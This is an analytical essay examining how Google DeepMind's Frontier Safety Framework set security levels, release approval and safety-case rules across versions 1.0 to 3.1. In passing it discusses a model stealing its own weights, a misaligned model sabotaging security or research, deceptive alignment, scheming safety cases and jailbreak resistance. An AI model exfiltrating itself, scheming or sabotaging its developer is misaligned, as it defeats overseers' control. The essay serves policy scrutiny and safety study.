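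### Does a weak user imply a weak thief?

Google DeepMind acknowledged in version 2.0 that the theft of a model able to help with a mass-casualty weapon "could be highly damaging". It still recommended SL2, reasoning that the model would give a substantial boost to people with few resources, who were unlikely to be able to steal it. In version 3.0, the company widened this group to actors with low to medium resources and said they were unlikely to pose a threat at the level of RAND's OC3.

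This argument assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. An employee could post the weights online, or a criminal gang could sell them, and the buyer would need no hacking skills. The people who downloaded Meta's leaked model did not have to break into Meta. Weak attackers may also become more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's report, expects AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources.

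The best reply is that capable thieves usually have reasons to keep what they steal. An intelligence agency wants an advantage over its rivals, which it would lose by publishing the model, and it can probably find weapons scientists without a chatbot's help. An amateur could get the weights only if a capable thief stole them and then passed them on, which is less likely than the theft alone. If much stronger security is expensive, a developer could reasonably decide that the remaining risk does not justify it.

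DeepMind's argument is convincing for spies but less so for criminals, who often sell what they steal. It doesn't work for insiders who want to make the model public, out of a grievance or on principle. Because SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, the argument is a fair reason to choose a level below SL4 but a poor reason to choose SL2.

### Cyber defence and the cost of security

DeepMind used a different argument for its two cyber thresholds in version 2.0. One threshold covered cheap, automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the other covered high-impact attacks at a tenth of the usual cost or less. DeepMind wrote that cybersecurity might improve as models reached these levels, so the net harm from stolen weights was unclear. It treated that uncertainty as a reason against any security that would slow innovation.

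In version 3.0, Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model of this kind "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It still recommended SL2, which by RAND's definition is not meant to stop a serious attempt at theft by a state. DeepMind was in effect accepting that a state might steal the model and relying on automated defences and "social adaptation" to limit the damage.

Defenders have often been slow to adapt. RAND cites SamSam, a ransomware campaign that ran from 2015 to 2018 and exploited flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. An AI system that repairs vulnerable code in minutes helps only once somebody installs the repair. AI could speed up installation too, and a developer could give defenders access to a model before attackers have anything comparable.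 But theft of the model's weights would shorten that head start, so the prospect of better defence is partly a reason to strengthen security.

RAND says SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also says that well-designed interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity considerably, because most staff can do their work without being able to copy the weights. DeepMind's argument that higher security levels slow innovation is therefore stronger against SL4 than against SL3, which is one level above its recommendation. DeepMind has not published an estimate of the effect at either level.

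It used similar reasoning for harmful manipulation, where it said that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself.

### Models that do AI research

DeepMind reasoned differently about models that can speed up AI research. It recommended SL3 because a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones and so acquire the other dangerous capabilities. It thought this might have long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI.

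Version 3.0 kept SL3 and added an argument against going higher. DeepMind expected the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. DeepMind's recommended levels are for weights, but if much of the value is in the workflows, a thief will want those as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with this kind of knowledge, which exists in source code, documents and people's heads. Some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

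DeepMind recommended SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research. It warned that anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly reach far more powerful capabilities, with potentially catastrophic results. It accepted that this level of security might substantially hinder innovation, but emphasised that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

Even SL4 may be too low here. A model that can replace a laboratory's researchers would plausibly be a top-priority target for the most capable states, and RAND designed SL5 for that case. Nobody could achieve SL5, which would be a good reason to recommend SL4, but DeepMind doesn't give that reason. Nevo has since proposed a US national programme to reach SL5.

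Since version 3.0, DeepMind has also said that these security measures guard against a model stealing its own weights. It admits that RAND did not design the scale for this problem, but says it uses the scale as the most useful reference available.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google DeepMind introduced Security Level 2+ in version 3.1 for all three remaining misuse thresholds. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. DeepMind gives these examples:

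- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- tests in which a red team imitates well-resourced attackers
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

The same version extends the purpose of security to include preventing unauthorised modification of the weights as well as theft. This goes further than the RAND report DeepMind used as a template, which left tampering out of scope.

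Level 2+ largely addresses the attackers in RAND's OC3, but its protection is weaker than SL3. RAND says that giving fewer people access to the weights is a critical part of reducing insider risk. At Level 2+, DeepMind would vet and monitor insiders more closely, but measures to prevent an employee from accessing the weights alone appear only at Security Level 3.

Google may already have been doing some of this. Elsewhere in version 3.1, DeepMind says that "baseline controls", such as background checks, already effectively address the risk of insiders misusing a model at these thresholds. Misusing a model is different from stealing it, but if background checks are already a baseline control, the company can hardly count them as an added one.

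DeepMind has not explained why it raised the level in April 2026, and its change log states only the purpose. It barely changed its old justification for the weapons threshold, so DeepMind still argues that the likely users pose no OC3-level threat while recommending extra protection against much of OC3. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher calls the higher standard especially valuable now that AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. That may be DeepMind's reason too. But in 2024, about eight months before DeepMind recommended a level that doesn't cover insiders, RAND had reported that its experts generally agreed about the danger from them.

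### Principles without benchmarks

DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but not its benchmarks, which list concrete measures, so Google can choose how to reach each level. To claim SL2, it only has to show that it could probably stop OC2 attackers. This approach is reasonable because RAND accepts that a company may reach the same goal in a different way, and because Google builds much of its own infrastructure, which a generic checklist might fit badly.

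The drawback is that a goal is harder for outsiders to check than a list. RAND wrote its report partly because one security team's idiosyncratic judgement can affect the public, and it wanted companies and governments to share an understanding of what security measures achieve. The benchmarks help by showing when a company consistently falls short of what experts expect. DeepMind lists examples, such as endpoint security and physical controls for SL2 in version 3.0, but only as measures that a level "may include". It says Google's security undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but does not commit to publishing the results. Readers therefore have to trust the company's statement that its controls are "generally aligned" with a RAND level.

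### The exception for open release

DeepMind can also depart from the recommended level. In version 2.0, it said it might adjust a recommendation if its "empirical understanding of the risks" changed. For example, it might do so if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, this comparison has depended on whether the other models have weaker security, and the wording no longer includes "empirical".

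The other example has remained in every version since. DeepMind may set aside the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, points out that a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to share confidential data with the developer. The same arrangement makes it harder for anyone to monitor misuse. RAND observes that once the weights are public, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

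The exception makes sense for a model that turns out to be less dangerous than the threshold implied, if releasing its weights would do more good than protecting them. But DeepMind does not say how it would weigh the benefits against the risks, and it cannot undo a release if it gets this wrong. Since version 3.0, the exception has also been among the conditions for accepting a model's risk, including for models that can automate AI research. As written, the framework would let DeepMind meet the security condition for its most dangerous threshold by deciding to publish the weights.

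This is less alarming than it sounds, because open release is a form of external deployment, and a model at a critical level would still need an approved safety case for that. Such a case would be hard to make for a dangerous model, because anyone who downloaded the model could remove its safeguards.

### How much came from "wider research"

When Google DeepMind announced version 2.0, it said it had "drawn on wider research" to develop its security levels and recommend one for each threshold. The research it cites for the levels is RAND's. *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a RAND newsletter dated 30 May, presents RAND's final report as new, so the report came out about two weeks after version 1.0.

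DeepMind already knew most of the approach. Version 1.0 had cited RAND's interim report and matched DeepMind's own tiers to RAND's numbered levels. RAND also thanked Vijay Bolina, a contributor to version 1.0, among the experts who shared their insights. The final report gave DeepMind a finished set of definitions to cite and a good reason to drop its own tiers, which nobody else used.

DeepMind itself decided that a model useful for biological weapons needs protection from opportunistic hackers, while one that accelerates AI research needs protection from criminal syndicates. RAND did not supply this mapping, and stated that its levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". DeepMind's reasons in version 2.0 cite no study of who steals models or what happens afterwards. In May 2024 it had promised to match thresholds to protections once it understood the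 risks better. It matched them in February 2025, using a better scale, but the only new understanding it described was a set of brief arguments it could have made in version 1.0.

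## The claim that safeguards work only if every developer adopts them

DeepMind meant the security levels in version 2.0 for every developer of the most capable models. It warned that some safeguards, including these, have much less value to society unless developers apply them broadly. Separately, it wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

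The condition doesn't follow from the claim. A developer could accept that its precautions achieve little alone and still take them, because a little protection against a catastrophe may be worth the drawbacks. To justify the condition, DeepMind would also have to show that the drawbacks of acting alone outweigh the benefits.

### How the condition became a comparison

Neither statement appears in version 1.0, where Google DeepMind's plan to pause work or add further protocols did not depend on anyone else. There are faint hints of the later position in its reference to "prevailing industry safeguards" at one deployment level and in its aim of balancing risk against access and innovation.

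The condition in version 2.0 is broader than the claim behind it. DeepMind made the claim about unlisted "certain mitigations", but applied the condition to "the protocols described in this Framework". These include tests for dangerous capabilities, and a developer can learn something useful about its own model from such tests whether or not its rivals run any. Judging by the rest of the document, DeepMind was thinking mainly of security. It called its recommended security levels "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them, and it repeated the point for models that can automate AI research.

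In the announcement of version 2.0, Google DeepMind described security as a "collective-action problem" in which all developers would gain if everyone protected their models, but each achieves little alone. It urged developers to work towards common standards. It did not mention that its own adoption of safeguards might depend on theirs.

Google DeepMind had dropped the condition by September 2025. It kept the factual claim in the overview of version 3.0 and added that the safeguards are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole". But it also published criteria for deciding when a model's risk is acceptable, which allow comparisons with other companies' models.

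DeepMind can treat its protection of a model's weights as adequate, even if that protection is below the recommended level, when it matches or exceeds the security "applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". When deciding whether to release a model, DeepMind can consider what other companies have already made public. If a rival's model has reached the same critical level and has less effective safeguards against misuse, DeepMind reasons that releasing its own is "less likely to materially increase risk".

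| Version | Claim that some safeguards need the whole field | Condition on DeepMind's own adoption | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Absent | Absent | None |
| 2.0 | Present | Present | May justify lower security if similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| 3.0 | Present | Absent | May justify lower security, or the release of a model that people could misuse |
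| 3.1 | Present | Absent | As in 3.0, with the comparisons extended to tracked levels |

Version 2.0 compared a model with similar models already in use. If people have used those models widely without serious harm, that is some evidence that DeepMind set its threshold too low. Under version 3.0, the other model only needs to have weaker security, which gives a thief an easier target but is no evidence that the capability is harmless. DeepMind moved from reasoning that a model might not be dangerous to reasoning that the danger already exists, and its only stated reason for the change was the limited "marginal benefit" of stronger security in such cases.

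Rivals' models do not affect whether DeepMind counts its own model as dangerous. It measures the misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a model that gives terrorists substantial help would reach the threshold even if other models offered the same help. In version 2.0, DeepMind made an exception for one cyber threshold, which it measured against the AI tools of 2024. A fixed baseline is sensible because a developer that changed its baseline with every rival's release would soon lose track of how much danger there was.

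In version 3.1, Google DeepMind removed the words "for example" before its criteria, so the list now reads as complete. But the security criterion remains open because DeepMind can still "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate. It added "mitigations already in place" as a possible basis for that judgement. DeepMind applied both comparisons to the new tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but it allows only the security comparison for the stealth level.

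Dropping the condition made the framework stricter in one respect, because it removed an excuse for abandoning the whole framework. But under the new criteria, DeepMind can accept a risk partly because of what its rivals do and still follow its own rules, whereas a company that relied on the old condition would have had to set its protocols aside.

### What one developer's security achieves

To see how far the factual claim holds, suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen over some period. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that a single theft is enough to cause the harm. The chance that all five avoid theft is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 67 per cent.

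If one developer spends heavily on security and cuts its own chance to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 60 per cent. If all five do the same, it falls to about 10 per cent.

| Developers with strong security | Chance of at least one theft | Reduction from the latest developer to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | None |
| 1 | 60% | 7 points |
| 2 | 51% | 9 points |
| 3 | 40% | 11 points |
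| 4 | 26% | 14 points |
| 5 | 10% | 17 points |

Each developer's effort reduces the risk more as others join, and the last developer to act reduces it by more than twice as much as the first. DeepMind was right that the value of security is "significantly reduced" when others neglect it. The phrase "limited social utility" is harder to defend, because reducing the chance of a mass-casualty attack by seven percentage points would justify a great deal of spending, even by a company acting alone.

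Real thieves choose their targets, which strengthens DeepMind's case in one way. A thief who wants a dangerous model and doesn't care whose it is will turn to the least protected company. Strong security at four companies might then achieve very little if a fifth remained exposed. If one developer publishes its weights, anyone can have the capability, however well the other four guard theirs.

The collective-action argument is weaker for insider leaks. A Google employee who wants to leak a model can usually leak only Google's, so better security there does not send the leaker to another company. Insider risk was the gap in the security level DeepMind recommended for misuse until April 2026, so the argument is a poor excuse for having left that gap open.

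### Where the argument fails

The example assumes that the five developers are equally advanced. If one is well ahead, nobody else has a model as dangerous to steal, so cutting its chance of theft from 20 to 2 per cent cuts the total risk by the same amount. The leader can achieve this whole reduction without anyone else's cooperation. Its lead may last only months, but that still gives governments and companies time to prepare. The criteria in versions 3.0 and 3.1 handle this case better than the condition in version 2.0 did, because a sole leader has no similar model to compare with its own. Under version 2.0, even a leader could have pointed to other companies' failure to adopt similar protocols.

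The example also assumes that one theft does all the damage. That could be true of a model that helps someone make a contagious biological weapon, but it is less likely to be true of cybercrime, where five gangs with stolen models would probably do more harm than one. If harm grows with each theft, the number of thefts matters more than whether there is at least one. The expected number in the example is one, and a developer that improves its security reduces it by 0.18, regardless of what the other four do. In that case, the original argument holds only if the first thief shares the weights freely.

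DeepMind stretched the argument furthest by applying it to misalignment. In version 2.0, it wrote that effective protection against deceptive alignment requires safeguards on "all AI systems reaching critical capabilities". This is true in the sense that one uncontrolled system anywhere might do enormous damage, but it gives a developer little reason to relax control over its own model.

A criminal whom Google refuses can misuse a less careful company's model instead, so Google's refusal may prevent nothing. But if a misaligned model is helping to run Google's security systems or train its successor, it can use that access to do harm that a badly supervised model at another company would not have done anyway. Any harm from the other company's model would be in addition to this. Google would also bear much of the damage from sabotage of its own research, so it has a reason to prevent it even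 if no rival does.

DeepMind's later criteria partly recognise the difference. For decisions about releasing or internally deploying a model that can accelerate AI research, the listed considerations include how the model tends to behave, but not the safeguards on rivals' models. DeepMind does allow comparison with rivals when it judges security for the same model, although it also relies on that security to stop the model stealing its own weights. A rival's poor security doesn't make an escape from Google less harmful, so DeepMind shouldn't use the comparison in that judgement.

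This change is the best sign that DeepMind refined its thinking between February and September 2025. It replaced a condition on all safeguards with comparisons that it mostly limited to cases where one model can substitute for another. It did not say it had made this distinction, though, and the misplaced security comparison suggests that it may not have done so deliberately.

### Whether the comparisons lower standards

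Critics of such clauses fear that they let every developer's standards sink to those of the least careful one. DeepMind's security criterion does not require any developer to improve before the others do, so the five developers in the example could all leave their chance of theft at 20 per cent, and each could satisfy the criterion by pointing out that it matched the other four. The chance of at least one theft would still be 67 per cent.

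Something similar can happen with releases. The first company to publish a dangerous model with weak safeguards has no equally capable model to point to as an excuse, but every later company does. Each later company may be correct that its own release adds little risk, but the least careful company has then decided what all the others may do. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, has described this kind of danger. He worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), which hosted a conversation with him.

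The security comparison is also hard to make in practice, because outsiders can test a public model's capabilities and safeguards but cannot easily inspect how a company protects its weights. DeepMind does not say how it would learn about other companies' security, or whether it would compare itself with the best-protected similar model, a typical one or the worst.

The main reply is that restraint by one company can have serious drawbacks and provide very little protection. A developer that holds back a model may lose customers and researchers to less careful companies, along with some of its influence over them. It also denies honest users a useful product while dishonest users get the same capability elsewhere. This argument is convincing when an equally capable model is already public and poorly protected. It is less convincing for security, because when a company guards its weights better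 than its rivals do, the main drawback is slower research, and ordinary users lose nothing directly.

Google has recently accepted some of the disadvantages of holding back a model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. Mowshowitz noted that Google's safety assessment could not rule out that the model had reached several of the framework's thresholds. But the decision doesn't show that Google would act alone, because OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the American government when it launched that model earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

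Other developers have also written clauses about competitors, and DeepMind's is less demanding than OpenAI's. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do this only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under DeepMind's security criterion, matching the other developer's security is enough, and DeepMind's criteria include no promise to tell the public when it has relied on a rival's model.

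Anthropic tied its clause to its position in the race. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This condition fits the theft example fairly well, since a leader's restraint does the most good. It also calls for restraint when restraint is easiest for a company, and excuses the company in a close race, when there may be several dangerous models and little time to make any of them safe.

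OpenAI's promises address the objection better than DeepMind's criteria do. If every other developer had to keep stronger safeguards than the least careful one, and say so publicly, a rival with weak safeguards could lower standards only partway. DeepMind could add both requirements without giving up its argument about marginal risk.

### What DeepMind has done to bring about common standards

DeepMind says its safeguards need every developer's participation, so it is reasonable to ask what the company has done to get it. It made a start by recommending a security level for each threshold, which gave other developers something specific to copy or dispute. But none of the twelve developers on METR's list of published safety policies was Chinese, and publishing a policy falls far short of providing the "similar levels of protection" that DeepMind said society needed.

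In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government assess early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to lead the work. AI executives then took a wider proposal to a G7 meeting, which Hassabis attended. They wanted governments to share some oversight with companies through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that the offer needed a role for civil society and a way to enforce the results.

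Hassabis made his own proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

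Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body operating by the end of the year. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials, which suggests he was serious about the proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Fortune (2026) described growing momentum for the idea a week after Hassabis published it.

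If every frontier model had to pass a compulsory test, no developer could point to a careless rival's model in the American market as a reason to release its own. The test would be less effective against models whose developers publish the weights abroad, since people could still download them. Hassabis warned in the Axios interview that open models beyond any government's control might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

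The proposal does less for security, where DeepMind's argument for collective action is strongest. Hassabis listed "strong internal cybersecurity" and the vetting of key staff among the practices developers would be "encouraged" to adopt. Only the assessment before release would become compulsory. A developer might therefore have to prove that its public product was safe but could still leave the model's weights poorly guarded. The essay does not mention the RAND security levels that DeepMind has recommended to the industry since February 2025.

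A related gap exists for models that a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz collected several responses on this point in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Eli Tyre asked whether a company would escape oversight altogether if it never released a model but used it to develop more powerful ones. Aaron Scher thought much of the risk lay in such use, and doubted that the proposed body could verify or enforce a slowdown. Mowshowitz agreed with Peter Wildeford that an industry body could not replace government action and ran a heightened risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Mowshowitz still considered the proposal much better than nothing.

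Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a government agency, modelled on the American aviation regulator, with power to block unsafe models. Hassabis would begin with voluntary review and an industry-funded body, and he gave no date for making the tests compulsory. His approach could start sooner, but the least careful developer could decline to take part until the tests became compulsory.

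On 29 September 2026, Google joined a broader agreement. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* described four expected layers of control:

- internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
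- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- independent external auditors or evaluators who make their own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process.

The accord is voluntary, though its measures could eventually become law. Pichai said it gave the industry a way to cooperate on safety standards.

External auditors would help with one weakness in DeepMind's criteria, because they could check claims about security measures that outsiders cannot see. But the four layers set no common level of protection. The auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company that intended only weak security could pass. If the five developers in the example all signed, each could still have a 20 per cent chance of theft after its auditors confirmed that its security worked as designed. To reduce the total risk, the companies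 would also have to agree on a minimum level of security. DeepMind has had a level it could propose since February 2025.

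## Safety cases and the rules for release

Version 1.0's four deployment levels dealt with misuse of released models, which anyone with an account can query without stealing the weights. Google DeepMind called the measures illustrative and said they would need tailoring, because a dangerous capability may be closely tied to a useful one, harmful requests may look much like harmless ones, and the danger depends on how a company releases the model.

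Level 2 was the most specific. DeepMind would set a target that a red team had to confirm before release, and would aim to keep the number of incidents below a limit fixed in advance.

### One procedure for every threshold

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced the ladder with a single procedure for models at a critical level for misuse:

1. Staff build safeguards against the capability and write a safety case, improving both as they test.
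2. A corporate governance body reviews the case. The model becomes generally available only if the body finds the case adequate for every critical level the model has reached.
3. After release, DeepMind updates the case through red-teaming and new threat models, and may change the safeguards too.

DeepMind explains in a footnote that it derived the procedure from the old level 2, found that it "extends naturally" to risks that would have needed level 3, and thought it worth applying to every critical level.

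The first part of that reason solves a problem with level 3, which called for completely preventing access. DeepMind had admitted that it did not know how to do this. A safety case can cover the same risk because reviewers can ask for stronger evidence when the danger is greater. The second part raises the standard for any capability that would have needed only level 1.

DeepMind could have worked out both parts in May 2024, without having used the framework. When it announced version 2.0, it said it had evaluated Gemini 2.0 but didn't mention any model it had put through a deployment level or any safeguard that had failed. In the version 2.0 document, it gave one further reason, that deployment safeguards are "more iterative" than security measures and depend more on the capability. Its staff may have found this out when they tried to assign a deployment level to each threshold, as they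 had promised, but DeepMind had already written in version 1.0 that the measures would need tailoring. The change therefore looks more like a design judgement than a lesson from use.

The judgement was mostly good. One critic had complained in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that nobody could tell whether a threshold was too high without knowing which protections went with it. From February 2025, every misuse threshold led to the same review, but readers still could not tell how strong the safeguards had to be.

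Dropping level 2's fixed numbers also had a drawback, because reviewers who see the results before deciding what counts as adequate may be tempted to accept whatever the safeguards achieved. Version 2.0 dropped the red-team test before release too, and for misuse it mentions red-teaming only after deployment. Version 3.0 brought it back as one example of testing before release. DeepMind called the new procedure "more rigorous", which is true compared with level 1 but doubtful compared with level 2. For a capability that would have needed level 3, release would previously have had to wait for a research breakthrough, but a persuasive argument might now be enough.

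Other developers have kept numbers of some kind. METR quotes OpenAI's policy of setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. A pass mark like xAI's may be too lenient, but outsiders can see the number and object to it.

### What a safety case must show

For example, in the current version of the framework, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can give people with low to medium resources enough help, in scenarios DeepMind has defined, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The safety case then has to show that, although the model can give this help, users are unlikely to get it from the released product.

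Google DeepMind lists five considerations, beginning with how well the safeguards work. It would measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. A high refusal rate alone is not enough. If the safeguards block 99 per cent of attempts to obtain a dangerous laboratory procedure, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If Google closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

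Someone who loses an account could open another, which is why DeepMind's list of possible safeguards includes user verification as well as account moderation. Real attempts are also not independent, because a jailbreak that works once may work every time, including for strangers who copy it. The safety case therefore also depends on how quickly Google finds and fixes jailbreaks. The list also includes monitoring, jailbreak patching and bug bounties (payments to people who report weaknesses).

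The next consideration is how likely misuse is and what would follow from it. A user who gets one dangerous answer still needs materials, practical skill and probably many more answers to make a weapon, which strengthens the safety case. But DeepMind also has to consider how the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. If the safety case relies on the model being bad at some step, better software around the model could make that argument out of date.

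The scope of the release matters too, since a small private trial gives fewer people a chance to misuse the model. DeepMind may also count it in favour of release if a rival's public model has weaker safeguards. Finally, it can look at how often people have tried to misuse similar models. This evidence is more useful for cybercrime than for biological weapons, because mass-casualty attacks are so rare that a few years without one prove little.

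From all this, DeepMind has to conclude that the release's effect on the likelihood of severe harm has been reduced to "an acceptable level". It gives no figure for that level and accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A figure would be hard to defend, because nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack. DeepMind could still publish a target for something it can measure, such as resistance to jailbreaks.

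Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how the company now organises some of this evidence. It has separate parts on the safeguards' coverage and their robustness to attack, and both parts deal with cyber misuse and chemical and biological harm.

The quality of a safety case also depends partly on who reviews it. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, warn that developers who write their own cases face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. They reviewed a case DeepMind had published about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and found new problems that materially affected the case's scope. The review did not cover misuse, but a company's own staff could miss problems in a misuse case for the same reasons.

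Barrett and colleagues could do this because the case was public. DeepMind does not commit in the framework to publishing its safety cases for misuse, and the framework lets the company decide when to involve outsiders. The GovAI researcher points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Anthropic has gone further by promising external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

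### Which releases need approval

Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind needed an approved safety case only for general availability, which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. A restricted preview for selected companies could proceed without one. In version 3.0, DeepMind extended the requirement to all external deployments.

Gemini 4 Argon shows why this matters. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google first gave the model to trusted cybersecurity partners while it worked on guardrails for a wider release. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that trusted defenders would get it "without cyber guardrails". The approval rule in version 2.0 would not have covered such a release,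 even though the release gives outsiders the dangerous capability directly and relies on choosing them well. Version 3.1 requires an approved safety case for it if the model has reached the critical level for cyberattacks. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching that level.

Version 3.1 also introduced the residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. DeepMind requires one for any model at a tracked or critical level, and also requires a safety case at critical levels. The review now also covers models at the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which need approval before external release.

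It is less clear what the safety case now contributes. Version 3.0 included the five considerations in the safety case. Version 3.1 moves them to the residual risk assessment, though its glossary still suggests basing a safety case on most of them. The two now seem to differ only in form, since a safety case has to set out an argument that a reviewer can assess.

| Version | Releases that need approval | What DeepMind must show | Pausing work |
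|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Those at deployment level 2 | Safeguards meet a target set in advance | "Would" pause or add protocols |
| 2.0 | General availability | An adequate safety case | "May" pause |
| 3.0 | All external releases | An adequate safety case | No such sentence |
| 3.1 | All external releases | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at critical levels | No such sentence |

Version 3.1 narrowed DeepMind's testing requirements in two ways, one of which lets it skip the full capability assessment for "low-risk" external releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. These releases still need approval, and the reviewers must find the risk acceptable even if they assume the model has reached a tracked or critical level. That is reasonable, because if a release would be safe even at that level, there is no need to test whether the model has reached it.

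DeepMind defines low-risk releases as small, private ones restricted to particular groups or organisations, but this definition takes little account of what those groups could do with the model. The exemption also calls for a safety case "where a CCL [critical capability level] has been reached", but a company that has skipped the tests may not know whether its model has reached one.

The second change concerns updated models. In version 3.0, DeepMind promised a new risk assessment whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Now it requires one only if it also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids unnecessary work, since a model that has become better at translation probably doesn't need new tests for biological weapons. But DeepMind has to predict, sometimes using lighter tests, whether the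 full tests would matter before it runs them.

DeepMind also changed its rules for updating a safety case after release. In version 2.0, it said it "will" make updates. Since version 3.0, it has said it "may" do so in response to monitoring, though any material update now goes back for review. In version 3.0, it also claimed that the process could "reliably prevent" the release of models with unacceptable risks, but it deleted "reliably" in version 3.1 without explanation.

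### The missing sentence about pausing

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind promised to pause work or add further protocols to ensure that no model would reach a critical level without appropriate security, or be released at that level without appropriate safeguards. In version 2.0, it dropped this stated purpose and said only that a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold.

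Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit the sentence. DeepMind probably deleted it deliberately, because version 3.0 keeps the next sentence of the same paragraph, about models still far from a critical level. Flynn and colleagues did not mention the deletion when they announced version 3.0. In both versions, DeepMind also says that adequate deployment safeguards are a condition for release but not for further development.

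There is a good argument that little was lost. Version 2.0 never committed DeepMind to pausing, and the company can pause without the framework's permission. The current rules are firmer about release, because a model at a critical level stays unreleased until the reviewers approve it. Development still has a security condition. Treating release and development differently makes sense for misuse, since outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it or otherwise gain access.

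METR's December 2025 survey supports this reading. It lists DeepMind among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and the eight with conditions for halting development, citing the criteria for acceptable risk in version 3.0. But its quotation from those criteria leaves out the sentences that exempt further development from the deployment condition.

The criteria also describe when a risk is acceptable without saying what DeepMind will do if it is not. METR quotes clearer commitments from two other companies. Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and OpenAI says it will halt development at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Over 16 months, as its models became more capable, DeepMind changed what it "would" do in such a case to what it "may" do, then removed the statement.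 It gave no reason for either change.

This weakens the framework, though only slightly for misuse, and most of the weakening had already happened in version 2.0. It matters more for models that can do AI research or evade oversight. METR notes that developers can detect and address some risks, such as deceptive alignment, only during training. For those risks, a review before deployment may come too late, and good security against theft does not show that it is safe to keep training the model.

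## Harmful manipulation as a new risk

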